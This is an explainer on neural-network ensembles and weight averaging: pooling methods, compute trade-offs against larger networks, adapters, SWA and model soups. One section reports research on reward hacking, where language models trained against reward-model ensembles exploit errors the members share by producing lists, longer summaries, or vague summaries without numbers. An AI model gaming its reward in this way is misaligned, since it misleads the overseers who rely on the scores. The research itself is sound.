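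Schulz and colleagues compared averaging densities with averaging quantiles, using three kinds of network output and seven ways of making ensembles. They scored forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for distributions that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Both methods generally improved on the average member. Averaging densities worked better for overconfident members, such as those trained on resampled versions of a dataset with only 506 examples. Averaging quantiles worked better for calibrated or underconfident members, and it outperformed averaging densities more often as datasets grew.

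Shifting and stretching the averaged quantiles to fit validation data often gave the best results, but was less reliable when there was little validation data. For classifiers, corrections for overconfidence should also be fitted to the averaged predictions, because averaging the probabilities of individually calibrated networks generally produces an underconfident ensemble.

### A weather model with four networks

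Google's WeatherNext 2 forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead with several separately trained networks. Alet, Price and colleagues describe the design, which they call a functional generative network (FGN), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). They trained four networks from independent starting weights. Each network has about 180 million weights and took about three days to train.

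The system treats two kinds of uncertainty separately. The four networks represent uncertainty about the model. To represent randomness in the weather, each network also receives 32 random numbers at every six-hour step, which alter its calculations so that each forecast is different. In the main tests, each network made 14 forecasts, for a total of 56, and each forecast used the same network throughout.

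Pooling equal numbers of forecasts from each network amounts to averaging their probability densities, and it keeps each forecast intact. If two networks place a storm on different coasts, the pool contains both tracks, whereas averaging the two weather maps would produce one map with two weakened storms.

FGN clearly outperformed GenCast, an earlier Google model that had beaten the leading physics-based system, and also predicted cyclone tracks significantly better. Google reports that WeatherNext 2 is more accurate than the earlier model on 99.9% of combinations of weather variable and forecast time. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using four networks, because each network also has about three times as many weights as GenCast and was trained differently.

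Google's *WeatherNext 2* announcement reports that the technology now supplies forecasts to Search, Gemini and Pixel Weather. For new projects, Google recommends its successor, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which also uses the FGN architecture.

### The same data or resampled data

Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a bootstrap sample, which is N examples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of N. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

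Resampling makes the members less alike but also less accurate. Suppose that five members trained on the full data each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, so their average has a variance of 0.60. If bagging lowers the correlation to 0.4 but raises each member's variance to 1.25, the average has a variance of 1.25 × (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 0.65, which is worse even though the members are less correlated.

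Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and data order provided enough variety. In tests by Schulz and colleagues, plain ensembles also generally seemed to have the best CRPS, though the study was not designed to rank ensemble methods. Bagging makes more sense for models that reach the same solution from every start, because their ensemble members would otherwise be identical. It can also help estimate data variability.

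### Forcing the members to disagree

The loss of an ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus the ensemble gain, so it seems natural to reward disagreement during training:

training loss = average member loss − λ · ensemble gain

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while setting λ = 1 trains the members on the loss of the pooled prediction, as if they were parts of one model. But a larger gain helps only if the members' average loss rises by less than the gain does.

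For large classifiers it usually rises by more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles using this method and three similar ones. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three 18-layer networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with λ = 0.5 and 70.2% with λ = 0.9.

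Their explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most inputs, and no probability can exceed 1. If four members each give the true class 0.99, they can disagree much only if at least one gives it a lower probability. Lowering one to 0.60 reduces the pooled probability to 0.89 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.11. A reward for disagreement could avoid this harm by acting only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but there is no way to identify these in advance during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test pictures on which the reward had produced the most disagreement.

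If this explanation is right, regression should be different, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The researchers did find that rewarding disagreement can help large regression networks. When they penalised disagreement in large classifiers instead, 74% of 149 ensembles did as well as before or better.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found much the same trade-off in language models with 3 to 51 million weights. They completed 62.5% of a model's training, then made a copy that saw the remaining data in a different order. They trained the original as usual and rewarded the copy for disagreeing with it. With λ = 1, the geometric gain was 2.3 to 2.7 times as large as without the reward, but the increase in the members' average loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra gain. With arithmetic pooling, the reward made the ensemble worse at all four model sizes.

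A milder reward, λ = 0.5, did slightly better. For the smallest model, it lowered the geometric pool's loss by 0.0009 bits per byte compared with an ordinary pair that split at the same point. Two models trained from separate seeds had a pooled loss 0.0228 bits per byte lower than the ordinary pair's, with practically the same average member loss, so separate training reduced the pooled loss about 24 times as much as the reward did. With only one pair per setting, the smaller difference could be noise.

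Ensemble members can also differ without being rewarded for it, for example because they have different architectures. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 four-network ensembles from a pool of trained image networks. When the members were equally good on average, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But choosing more accurate members helped much more, even though the most accurate networks made very similar predictions.

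## Choosing between several networks and one larger network

An ensemble's computation could instead go into one larger network. Which option does better depends on what is held equal when comparing them.

Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where D counts a token again each time training repeats it. The computation needed for a prediction is roughly proportional to N. The table compares an ensemble of four networks with two single networks, each of which takes as much computation to train as the whole ensemble.

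| Option | Weights | Training text | Training operations | Relative cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 4 × 100 million | the same 2 billion tokens for each | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| One network, same text | 400 million | 2 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| One network, more text | 200 million | 4 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |

An ensemble could outperform the 400-million-weight network and still do worse than the 200-million-weight one, which also takes less compute to run. But training the 200-million-weight network requires another 2 billion tokens, which may not exist.

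### A larger network with the same accuracy

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger network of similar accuracy lacks. They trained ten kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, using five random seeds for each kind, and combined networks of the same kind into ensembles of four or five. They also used 137 CIFAR-10 and 78 ImageNet networks from other researchers.

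One test compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Their improvements over one 18-layer network, calculated for each picture, had a correlation of 0.81, so both mostly helped on the same pictures.

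They also measured the ensembles' uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The pooled prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the extra 0.08 comes from the members' disagreement.

Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, but the difference was small among pictures that left the individual networks equally unsure. Disagreement therefore added little to the individual networks' own uncertainty as a sign that a picture was unfamiliar. Ensembles were also no more robust than their accuracy on ordinary pictures would suggest. Across single networks, error on ordinary pictures closely predicted error on altered or newly collected ones, and ensembles followed the same trend.

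These experiments compare single networks and ensembles at equal accuracy rather than equal computation, so they show that one network can match an ensemble, but not which option needs less computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and that the choice may depend on the budget.

Ensembles of image networks have sometimes outperformed a single network with the same total number of weights. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) compared one wide network with sixteen thinner ones of the same total size. On CIFAR-100, the wide network reached 80.6% accuracy and the sixteen together reached 82.52%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports the same effect for log loss, even at smaller total sizes.

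Theory for simpler models favours the single network. In a random-feature model, the hidden units keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for a fixed total number of features, one model always does better than several smaller ones if the penalty on large weights is set to its best value. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of random-feature models, each with more features than training examples, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Neither proof covers ordinary networks, which also train their hidden units and so can learn different features in separate runs.

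### Limited data and many passes

Developers of language models may soon have more computation than they can use on new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this situation by training networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more passes over the text or more weights eventually raised the loss, and the 1.4-billion-weight network did worse than one with 600 million.

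They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size. The best weight decay was over 30 times the usual value for the largest networks, and the loss now fell steadily with size:

loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02, with N in billions of weights

According to this curve, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43. Averaging the log probabilities of three networks with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than that. Averaging eight of them, with 2.4 billion weights in total, gave a loss of 3.32, while the curve predicts 3.45 for one network of that size.

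| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Best or limiting loss |
|---|---|
| One network, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One network of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-weight members | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of members | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17, but that estimate depends on curves fitted to at most five members and four network sizes. For an ensemble that was actually trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, the multiple was 3.75. Even an ensemble of unlimited 150-million-weight networks would have a higher loss than the 3.43 limit for one network.

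The advantage also held on a practical task, in which Kim and colleagues continued training a public 3-billion-weight model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion tokens with its original settings. Much of the gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which raised a single copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Ensembling added the other 4.8 points.

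### Why averaging reduces late overfitting

The settings chosen for a large ensemble in the table above used twice as many passes and half the weight decay, so each member overfitted more. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why this can help. Let S be the expected squared error of one member, and let C be the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. By the same calculation as for the variance of an average in the previous section, an ensemble of M members has an expected squared error of

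C + (S − C)/M

In their random-feature model, S keeps growing late in training while C stays bounded. Averaging therefore divides the growing part of the error, S − C, by M. Suppose that S rises from 1.0 to 1.2 between the 10th and 20th passes, while C falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A single network gets worse, but the error of four averaged networks falls from 0.775 to 0.75, so the ensemble should train for longer.

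The proof assumes noise-free targets and as many features as training examples, but small language models behaved similarly. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping point came later for ensembles with more members, with four members needing about 1.45 times as many passes as one, according to a fitted curve. Larger single networks had to stop earlier, with the best stopping point falling from 21 passes for the smallest to 6 for the largest.

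Yang and colleagues also compared four-member ensembles with wider or deeper single networks of the same total size. They trained everything for 40 passes and used the best checkpoint. The ensembles' losses were 0.12 to 0.20 nats per token lower. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Reducing the loss by 0.16 nats typically raises the probability given to the correct token by about 17%.) But none of these networks used weight decay, which also limits overfitting when tuned, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of an ensemble over a well-tuned single network.

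### When a second member is worth its cost

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay and then looked for the best division of a compute budget between weights, passes and members. They fitted their formula to runs on 25 to 400 million tokens. For a dataset of U tokens, they found that

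- two members become worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ · U^1.9 training operations
- three become worthwhile at about 4.8 × 10⁴ · U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, these thresholds are 2.2 × 10¹⁹ and 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, a network trained for one pass over that much text would have 5 million weights and take 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A second ensemble member therefore becomes worthwhile only with about 7,000 times as much computation. Below that threshold, a larger network or more passes are a better use of the computation.

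Yang and colleagues' four networks of 85 million weights took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, below the two-member threshold. Tuned weight decay might therefore have reversed their result, though the thresholds come from a different training set-up and may not apply exactly to theirs.

Above the threshold, extra weights speed up overfitting and extra members reduce it, so treating an ensemble as one network of the same total size fitted the results badly. The loss kept falling with ensembling up to the largest budget tested, 10²⁰ operations, but eventually rose with tuned single networks. In one test on 25 million tokens, adding a second member lowered the loss by 0.040 nats, while retuning the settings for the pair gained at most 0.006. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.004, so the benefit of retuning is uncertain.

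Training too many networks too briefly can also waste compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) divided 256 passes over 100 million tokens among networks with 1.8 billion weights each. Eight networks trained for 32 passes each did better together than sixteen trained for 16 each.

### The crossover with plentiful data

When there is enough fresh text, a larger network doesn't have the same problem with overfitting. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, in several families of language models, the ensemble gain fell with network size N as N to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. The loss above the irreducible minimum set by the unpredictability of text fell faster, with powers between −0.16 and −0.31. In the Pythia family, making the networks ten times larger reduces the ensemble gain by about 27% and the loss above the minimum by about 36%.

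An ensemble wins if its gain exceeds the improvement from using one larger network. To find out when that happens, write the average loss of a member as E + aN^(−α), where E includes everything that doesn't depend on size. The ensemble gain is (1 − 1/M) · cN^(−γ). One network with MN weights, trained on the same data, improves on a member by

aN^(−α) − a(MN)^(−α) = a(1 − M^(−α)) · N^(−α)

Setting the gain equal to this improvement gives the crossover size:

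N* = [a(1 − M^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/M))]^(1/(α − γ))

If γ is smaller than α, the improvement from using a larger network shrinks faster than the gain from averaging, so ensembles do better above N* weights per member. With M = 2, α = 0.3, γ = 0.15 and N in billions, the crossover is at about 6.8 trillion weights per member if a is 10 times c, but at 1.5 trillion if a is 8 times c. Small measurement errors can therefore change the predicted crossover greatly.

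The crossover is later if the larger network can also train on more data. For the same training compute, it could have √M times as many weights and train on √M times as many tokens. If size and data contribute equally to the loss, as they do when their exponents are equal and compute is allocated optimally, the improvement becomes 2a(1 − M^(−α/2)) · N^(−α). In the example, this raises the crossover by about 40%.

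Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict a crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member for pairs of Pythia networks with the same training data. For the DataDecide family, matched on training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges include only the uncertainty about the irreducible loss, so the true uncertainty is larger.

In the matched comparisons on ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger network, though the gap generally shrank as the networks grew. But many ensembles had a lower loss on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs, where the members disagreed more.

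The choice of budget affected the result of one comparison. A pair of DataDecide networks with 371 million weights each had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte. A single network with 759 million weights and the same amount of training data did worse, with a loss of 0.5650. But a single network with 598 million weights, trained on more data with almost the same compute as the pair, matched the pair's loss. All of these networks were existing checkpoints, and none had been tuned for either budget.

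Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from such differences. Abe and colleagues compared models of matched accuracy, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied models trained without heavy reuse of data. Kim and colleagues trained on a small dataset many times over, which limits how much extra weights can help. Poor tuning doesn't explain the whole advantage of ensembles, because ensembles still performed better when Kim and colleagues, and separately Baron and colleagues, tuned the weight decay.

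### Lowering the cost per prediction

An ensemble can take less computation to run than a single large network of the same accuracy. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports that two medium-sized image networks matched the accuracy of a much larger one with 20.5 billion operations per picture instead of 37 billion. A cascade, which runs another network only when confidence in the answer so far is too low, matched the larger network with 5.4 times fewer operations on average.

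Distillation goes further by training one network, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Train the ensemble on the real text.
2. Generate new text from the ensemble's averaged predictions, without a prompt.
3. Train a new network from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text.

The ensemble of eight networks had a loss of 3.32, and the best single network of 300 million weights had 3.57. A student network of that size reached 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit with one-eighth of the weights.

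Much of this improvement didn't require an ensemble. When the teacher was a single network of 300 million weights, a student of the same size reached about 3.43, roughly two-thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36. Distillation also takes extra compute to generate text and train the student. The student gives only one prediction, so measuring the disagreement between members still requires the ensemble.

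The table gives a starting point for each kind of limit. You can check the choice with a small trial by training a two-member ensemble and one network twice the size of a member, then comparing the ensemble's validation loss with the larger network's.

| Main limit | What to hold equal | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Data, with computation to spare | Dataset and total training compute | Tune one network's size, weight decay and number of passes. Add members when more weights or passes bring little improvement. |
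| Training compute, with fresh data available | Total training compute | Train one larger network on more data. Consider an ensemble for specialised inputs on which runs disagree strongly. |
| Cost per prediction | Operations or time per answer | Distil an ensemble into one network. If that isn't practical, compare a small ensemble or a cascade with one larger network. |

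## Sharing training and averaging weights to save cost

Distillation reduces the computation needed to run an ensemble, but it requires training the ensemble first. Sharing part of the training among members reduces the training computation. Averaging the weights of several networks into one saves computation at prediction time instead, but works only under narrower conditions.

### Snapshots from a single run

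A snapshot ensemble takes all its members from one training run. The learning rate falls until the network settles, and the program saves a copy. The learning rate then jumps back up to try to push the network into another basin, and falls again before the next copy. Five snapshots can take as little training as one network, but each prediction still requires running all five.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of 16-member ensemble of image networks that started from the same pretrained weights. On CIFAR-100, snapshots reached 77.0% accuracy, hardly better than a single network (76.6%) and well below 16 separately fine-tuned networks (79.8%). On HAM10000, about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, snapshots came closer to the separate networks, with 84.9% accuracy compared with 85.8%, while a single network reached 84.1%.

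To measure how much ensemble members lose by being related, Lion and colleagues gave every five-member ensemble the same total training. They took their checkpoints from one long run with a constant learning rate, so the checkpoints, unlike true snapshots, stayed in one basin.

| Source of the five members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (One network alone) | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
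| Checkpoints of one long run | 94.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Copies that split early in training | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Separate runs | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

The checkpoints gave 70% of the improvement from separate runs on CIFAR-10, but only 32% and 40% on the two harder datasets.

### Branching from a common checkpoint

Branching means training one network for a while, copying it, and finishing each copy with a different data order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of this in small language models with 0.8 to 170 million weights. They split runs at four points, between 0.5% and 62.5% of the way through training, and compared the ensemble gain of each pair with that of two networks trained separately from the start. If the split comes at point b of a run of length T, then

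lost share of the ensemble gain ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

The exponent is below 1, so even a little shared training removes much of the gain. The saving grows more slowly, because a pair of networks that shares a fraction b/T of its training saves only half that fraction of the pair's total training.

| Shared part of training | Training saved by a pair | Ensemble gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
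| 25% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |

Adding more networks doesn't make up for the gain lost by sharing the first half of training. Five networks that split halfway take as much training as three separate ones (0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3). By the 1 − 1/M rule, three separate networks get 67% of the gain of an unlimited separate ensemble. An unlimited number of networks that split halfway would get 37% of that gain, less than the 50% from two separate networks, and five get about 0.8 × 0.37 = 30%.

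The law is a fit to a narrow set of experiments, with one parent network and one separate comparison network per size. It must fail for very late splits, because at b = T the copies are identical and the whole gain is lost, whereas the formula gives a loss of 86%. It may not hold for other kinds of training either, since Frankle's image classifiers, which saw the same pictures many times, disagreed at about the same rate for most split times.

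Branching makes more sense when the shared part of training is already done. Someone who fine-tunes a public language model starts from a common checkpoint anyway, and pretraining several models from scratch is usually infeasible.

### Adapters on one pretrained model

Fine-tuning a large model five times still produces five large models to store. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and training only a small correction:

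W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so the correction has 12,288 weights, or about 2% as many. An adapter ensemble trains several such corrections from different random starts on one frozen model. Compared with 16 full networks, the 16-member ensemble of Mühlematter and colleagues needed about one-fourteenth as many weights and one-ninth as much memory for predictions, but took about as long to train.

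Their adapter ensembles also classified pictures better than the full networks did:

| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss | Skin lesion accuracy | Skin lesion log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6% | 1.181 | 84.1% | 1.138 |
| 16 such networks | 79.8% | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.536 |
| One network with an adapter | 79.6% | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.569 |
| 16 adapters | 82.5% | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.342 |

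On CIFAR-100 the advantage came from better members. One network with an adapter was already about as accurate as 16 fully fine-tuned networks, and ensembling then added 2.9 points for adapters and 3.2 for full networks. This can't explain the result on skin lesions, where a single adapter was slightly less accurate than a fully fine-tuned network but ensembling added 4.8 points instead of 1.7. The adapters there do seem to have complemented one another better. (The researchers split the lesion data by picture, so pictures of the same lesion could be in both the training and test sets. This could make every method look better than it would be on new patients.)

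Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a much less favourable result for language models. They froze a model 62.5% of the way through training and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. The ensemble gain was two to four times smaller than for pairs that continued training all their weights from the same checkpoint. It was only 9% to 18% of the gain from separate runs. Raising the adapters' rank improved the individual members, but even the largest adapters gave less than half the gain of pairs that trained all their weights. Two pooled adapters also had a higher loss than one network that continued its ordinary training.

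The two studies made different comparisons on different tasks. All of Mühlematter's networks, including the fully fine-tuned ones, started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment couldn't show what separate pretraining would have added. Mühlematter's adapters adjusted a finished model to a new task, while Ravanbakhsh's had to take over more than a third of pretraining, which is hard to do with a small correction. An adapter ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice for fine-tuning, but its members share any mistakes that come from the pretrained model.

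### Reward models and shared mistakes

Shared mistakes matter in reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

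Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy as a reward model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and a chat assistant.

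The team then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble to choose among a language model's candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the same language model without selection. For the largest size, the win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble using different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with one using different pretraining seeds.

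Neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles, the models learned to give answers that all the members overrated. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparison data, but roughly half of the assistant's answers after training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

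Later work has found the same limit in more varied ensembles. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four different language models, including the one being trained. The reward became smoother, and the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why disagreement among judges gives no warning of an error they all share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. Their scores are then the same as those accurate judges would give if long answers really were one point better, so no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the error. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

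They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If the errors of M judges have correlation r, the formula for the variance of an average gives

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Extra judges delay exploitation by more than this factor of 1.5. If the errors on K candidates are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, the largest error is on average at most s√(2 ln K). Averaging 1.5 effective judges divides s² by 1.5, so K can rise from 32 to 32^1.5, or about 180 candidates, before this limit reaches its one-judge level.

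The measured benefit was modest. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Using five judges instead of one to choose among the answers raised the share of questions answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Together, the five judges chose a correct answer for 10% of the questions, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

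*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model trained against n reward models approaches the best achievable reward at a rate of 1/√n if the reward models' errors cancel on average. Errors that the reward models share limit how close the model can get to that reward. Pretraining the reward models from different seeds removes some of the shared errors, but all of Eisenstein's reward models for a task still learned from the same human comparisons.

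### When averaging weights works

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can produce a useless network. The two equivalent networks in the first section both compute f(x) = x, and averaging their predictions also gives x. But averaging their weights makes every weight zero, so the output no longer depends on x.

Averaging weights works much better for networks whose weights are close together. Take the tiny network v · ReLU(wx) with the input x = 1. If w and v are both 1.1, the output is 1.21, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.81, so the average prediction is 1.01. Averaging the weights gives w = v = 1 and an output of 1.00, which is only 0.01 below the average prediction even though the two networks' outputs differ by 0.40.

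Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, show that this holds for any smooth network. Write each weight vector as the average plus a deviation Δᵢ. Then

f(θᵢ) ≈ f(average) + gradient · Δᵢ + terms of size Δᵢ²

The deviations sum to zero, so averaging the predictions cancels the middle term, and the two methods differ only in the squared terms. In the example, doubling the deviations, which changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.8, doubles the difference between the networks to 0.80 and quadruples the difference between the methods to 0.04.

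In most useful cases, the networks are farther apart than this approximation strictly covers. Whether averaging works then depends on whether the loss stays low between them, that is, whether they lie in one basin. For two networks, this is easy to test by averaging their weights and evaluating the resulting network on validation data.

### Averaging along one run

Checkpoints from the late part of one run usually meet this condition. Izmailov and colleagues average them in a procedure called stochastic weight averaging, or SWA:

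1. Train normally for about 75% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, or one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
3. At the end of each epoch or cycle, add the current weights to a running average. If the average already contains n networks, the new average is (n · old average + current weights)/(n + 1).
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals with stored averages, pass the training data through the final network once to recompute them.

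Step 4 is easy to forget. The stored averages describe the signals inside the individual checkpoints, and the averaged network produces different signals. Most transformers don't need this step because they use layer normalisation, which stores no such averages.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ensembles in the second column contain 6 to 12 checkpoints, collected with short learning-rate cycles in the time it takes to train one network.

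| Network | Ordinary training | Ensemble of checkpoints | SWA, same training | SWA, 1.5 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| 164-layer residual network | 78.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| Wide residual network | 80.8% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 82.2% |

One averaged network therefore recovered much or all of the benefit of the checkpoint ensemble. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a public 50-layer network from 76.15% to 76.97%, but this was not compared with ten more epochs of ordinary training.

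In a simple model, averaging weights helps by reducing the noise that training leaves in them. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature h, a constant learning rate η keeps the weights bouncing around the lowest point. If the gradient noise has variance σ², the weights have a variance of about ησ²/(2h) in each direction. Averaging n independent positions divides this variance by n, just as dividing the learning rate by n would. Consecutive checkpoints are not independent, so averaging them reduces the variance by less.

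Izmailov and colleagues saw this effect most strongly when they trained a wide residual network at a constant learning rate throughout. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, and averaging their weights gave a network that was 81.7% accurate. They think SWA also generalises better because it finds the centre of a wide, flat region, while ordinary training stops near the edge. The valley model doesn't depend on this explanation, and they acknowledge a dispute over whether flatness alone explains good generalisation.

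Language models can be trained with a rolling average of their weights. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes latest weight averaging, which averages a window of recent checkpoints as training goes on, and reports that it speeds up training significantly on image and language tasks. It suggests that averaging may substitute for lowering the learning rate. If so, the average could provide an early estimate, during a long pretraining run, of how good the model would be after the learning rate had fallen, without interrupting the run.

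By the same reasoning, averaging should help little once the learning rate is close to zero, because the last checkpoints are then almost identical. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues found that an exponentially weighted average of the weights over an ordinary run, with a falling learning rate, performed about as well as the final network.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

People who fine-tune a model often train several versions with different learning rates, seeds and other settings, then keep only the best. *Model soups* (2022) recommends averaging the weights of these versions instead. The average is often better than the best single version and takes no more computation to run.

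One poor or incompatible model can spoil the average, so it is safer to choose the ingredients one at a time:

1. Rank the models by validation accuracy and start with the best.
2. Average in the next model, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
3. Repeat until every model has had a turn, and test the result on data that played no part in the selection.

Soups work because models fine-tuned from shared weights usually stay in the same loss basin. Kwok and colleagues note that language models can be an exception. The validation check in step 2 detects such cases.

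*UMM-RM* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions also made them more reliable on unfamiliar data.

### Matching the units of separate networks

Separately trained networks usually lie in different loss basins, but part of the distance between them may come only from the order of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders the units of one network to match the other before averaging their weights.

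In the two-unit example, each unit has an input weight and an output weight. The score of a possible match is the product of the two input weights plus the product of the two output weights. The first network's first unit, with weights (1, 1), scores −2 with the second network's first unit, (−1, −1), and 2 with its second unit, (1, 1). Swapping the second network's units therefore gives the highest total score and makes the two networks identical, so their average still computes x.

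Larger networks have too many orderings to try them all. A 50-layer residual network has about 10^55,109. Standard methods can quickly find the best ordering for a single layer, but reordering one layer's units also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the layers can't be solved separately. Ainsworth and colleagues go through the layers in random order, find the best ordering for each while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. They also tried matching units that respond similarly to the training examples, and learning the ordering by gradient descent. Gradient descent worked best but took far more computation.

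All three methods removed the loss barrier between small networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the barrier between two 20-layer residual networks disappeared only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

Matching also failed for networks early in training, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering of units can connect. They suspect that networks of ordinary width differ in ways that a one-to-one matching of units can't capture, for example when one unit in the first network computes what a combination of units computes in the second.

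They also tested whether merging could help an organisation that might hold two datasets it isn't allowed to combine. They split CIFAR-100 into two unbalanced parts, trained a network on each, and merged the two networks. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than averaging the two networks' predictions or training one network on all the data.

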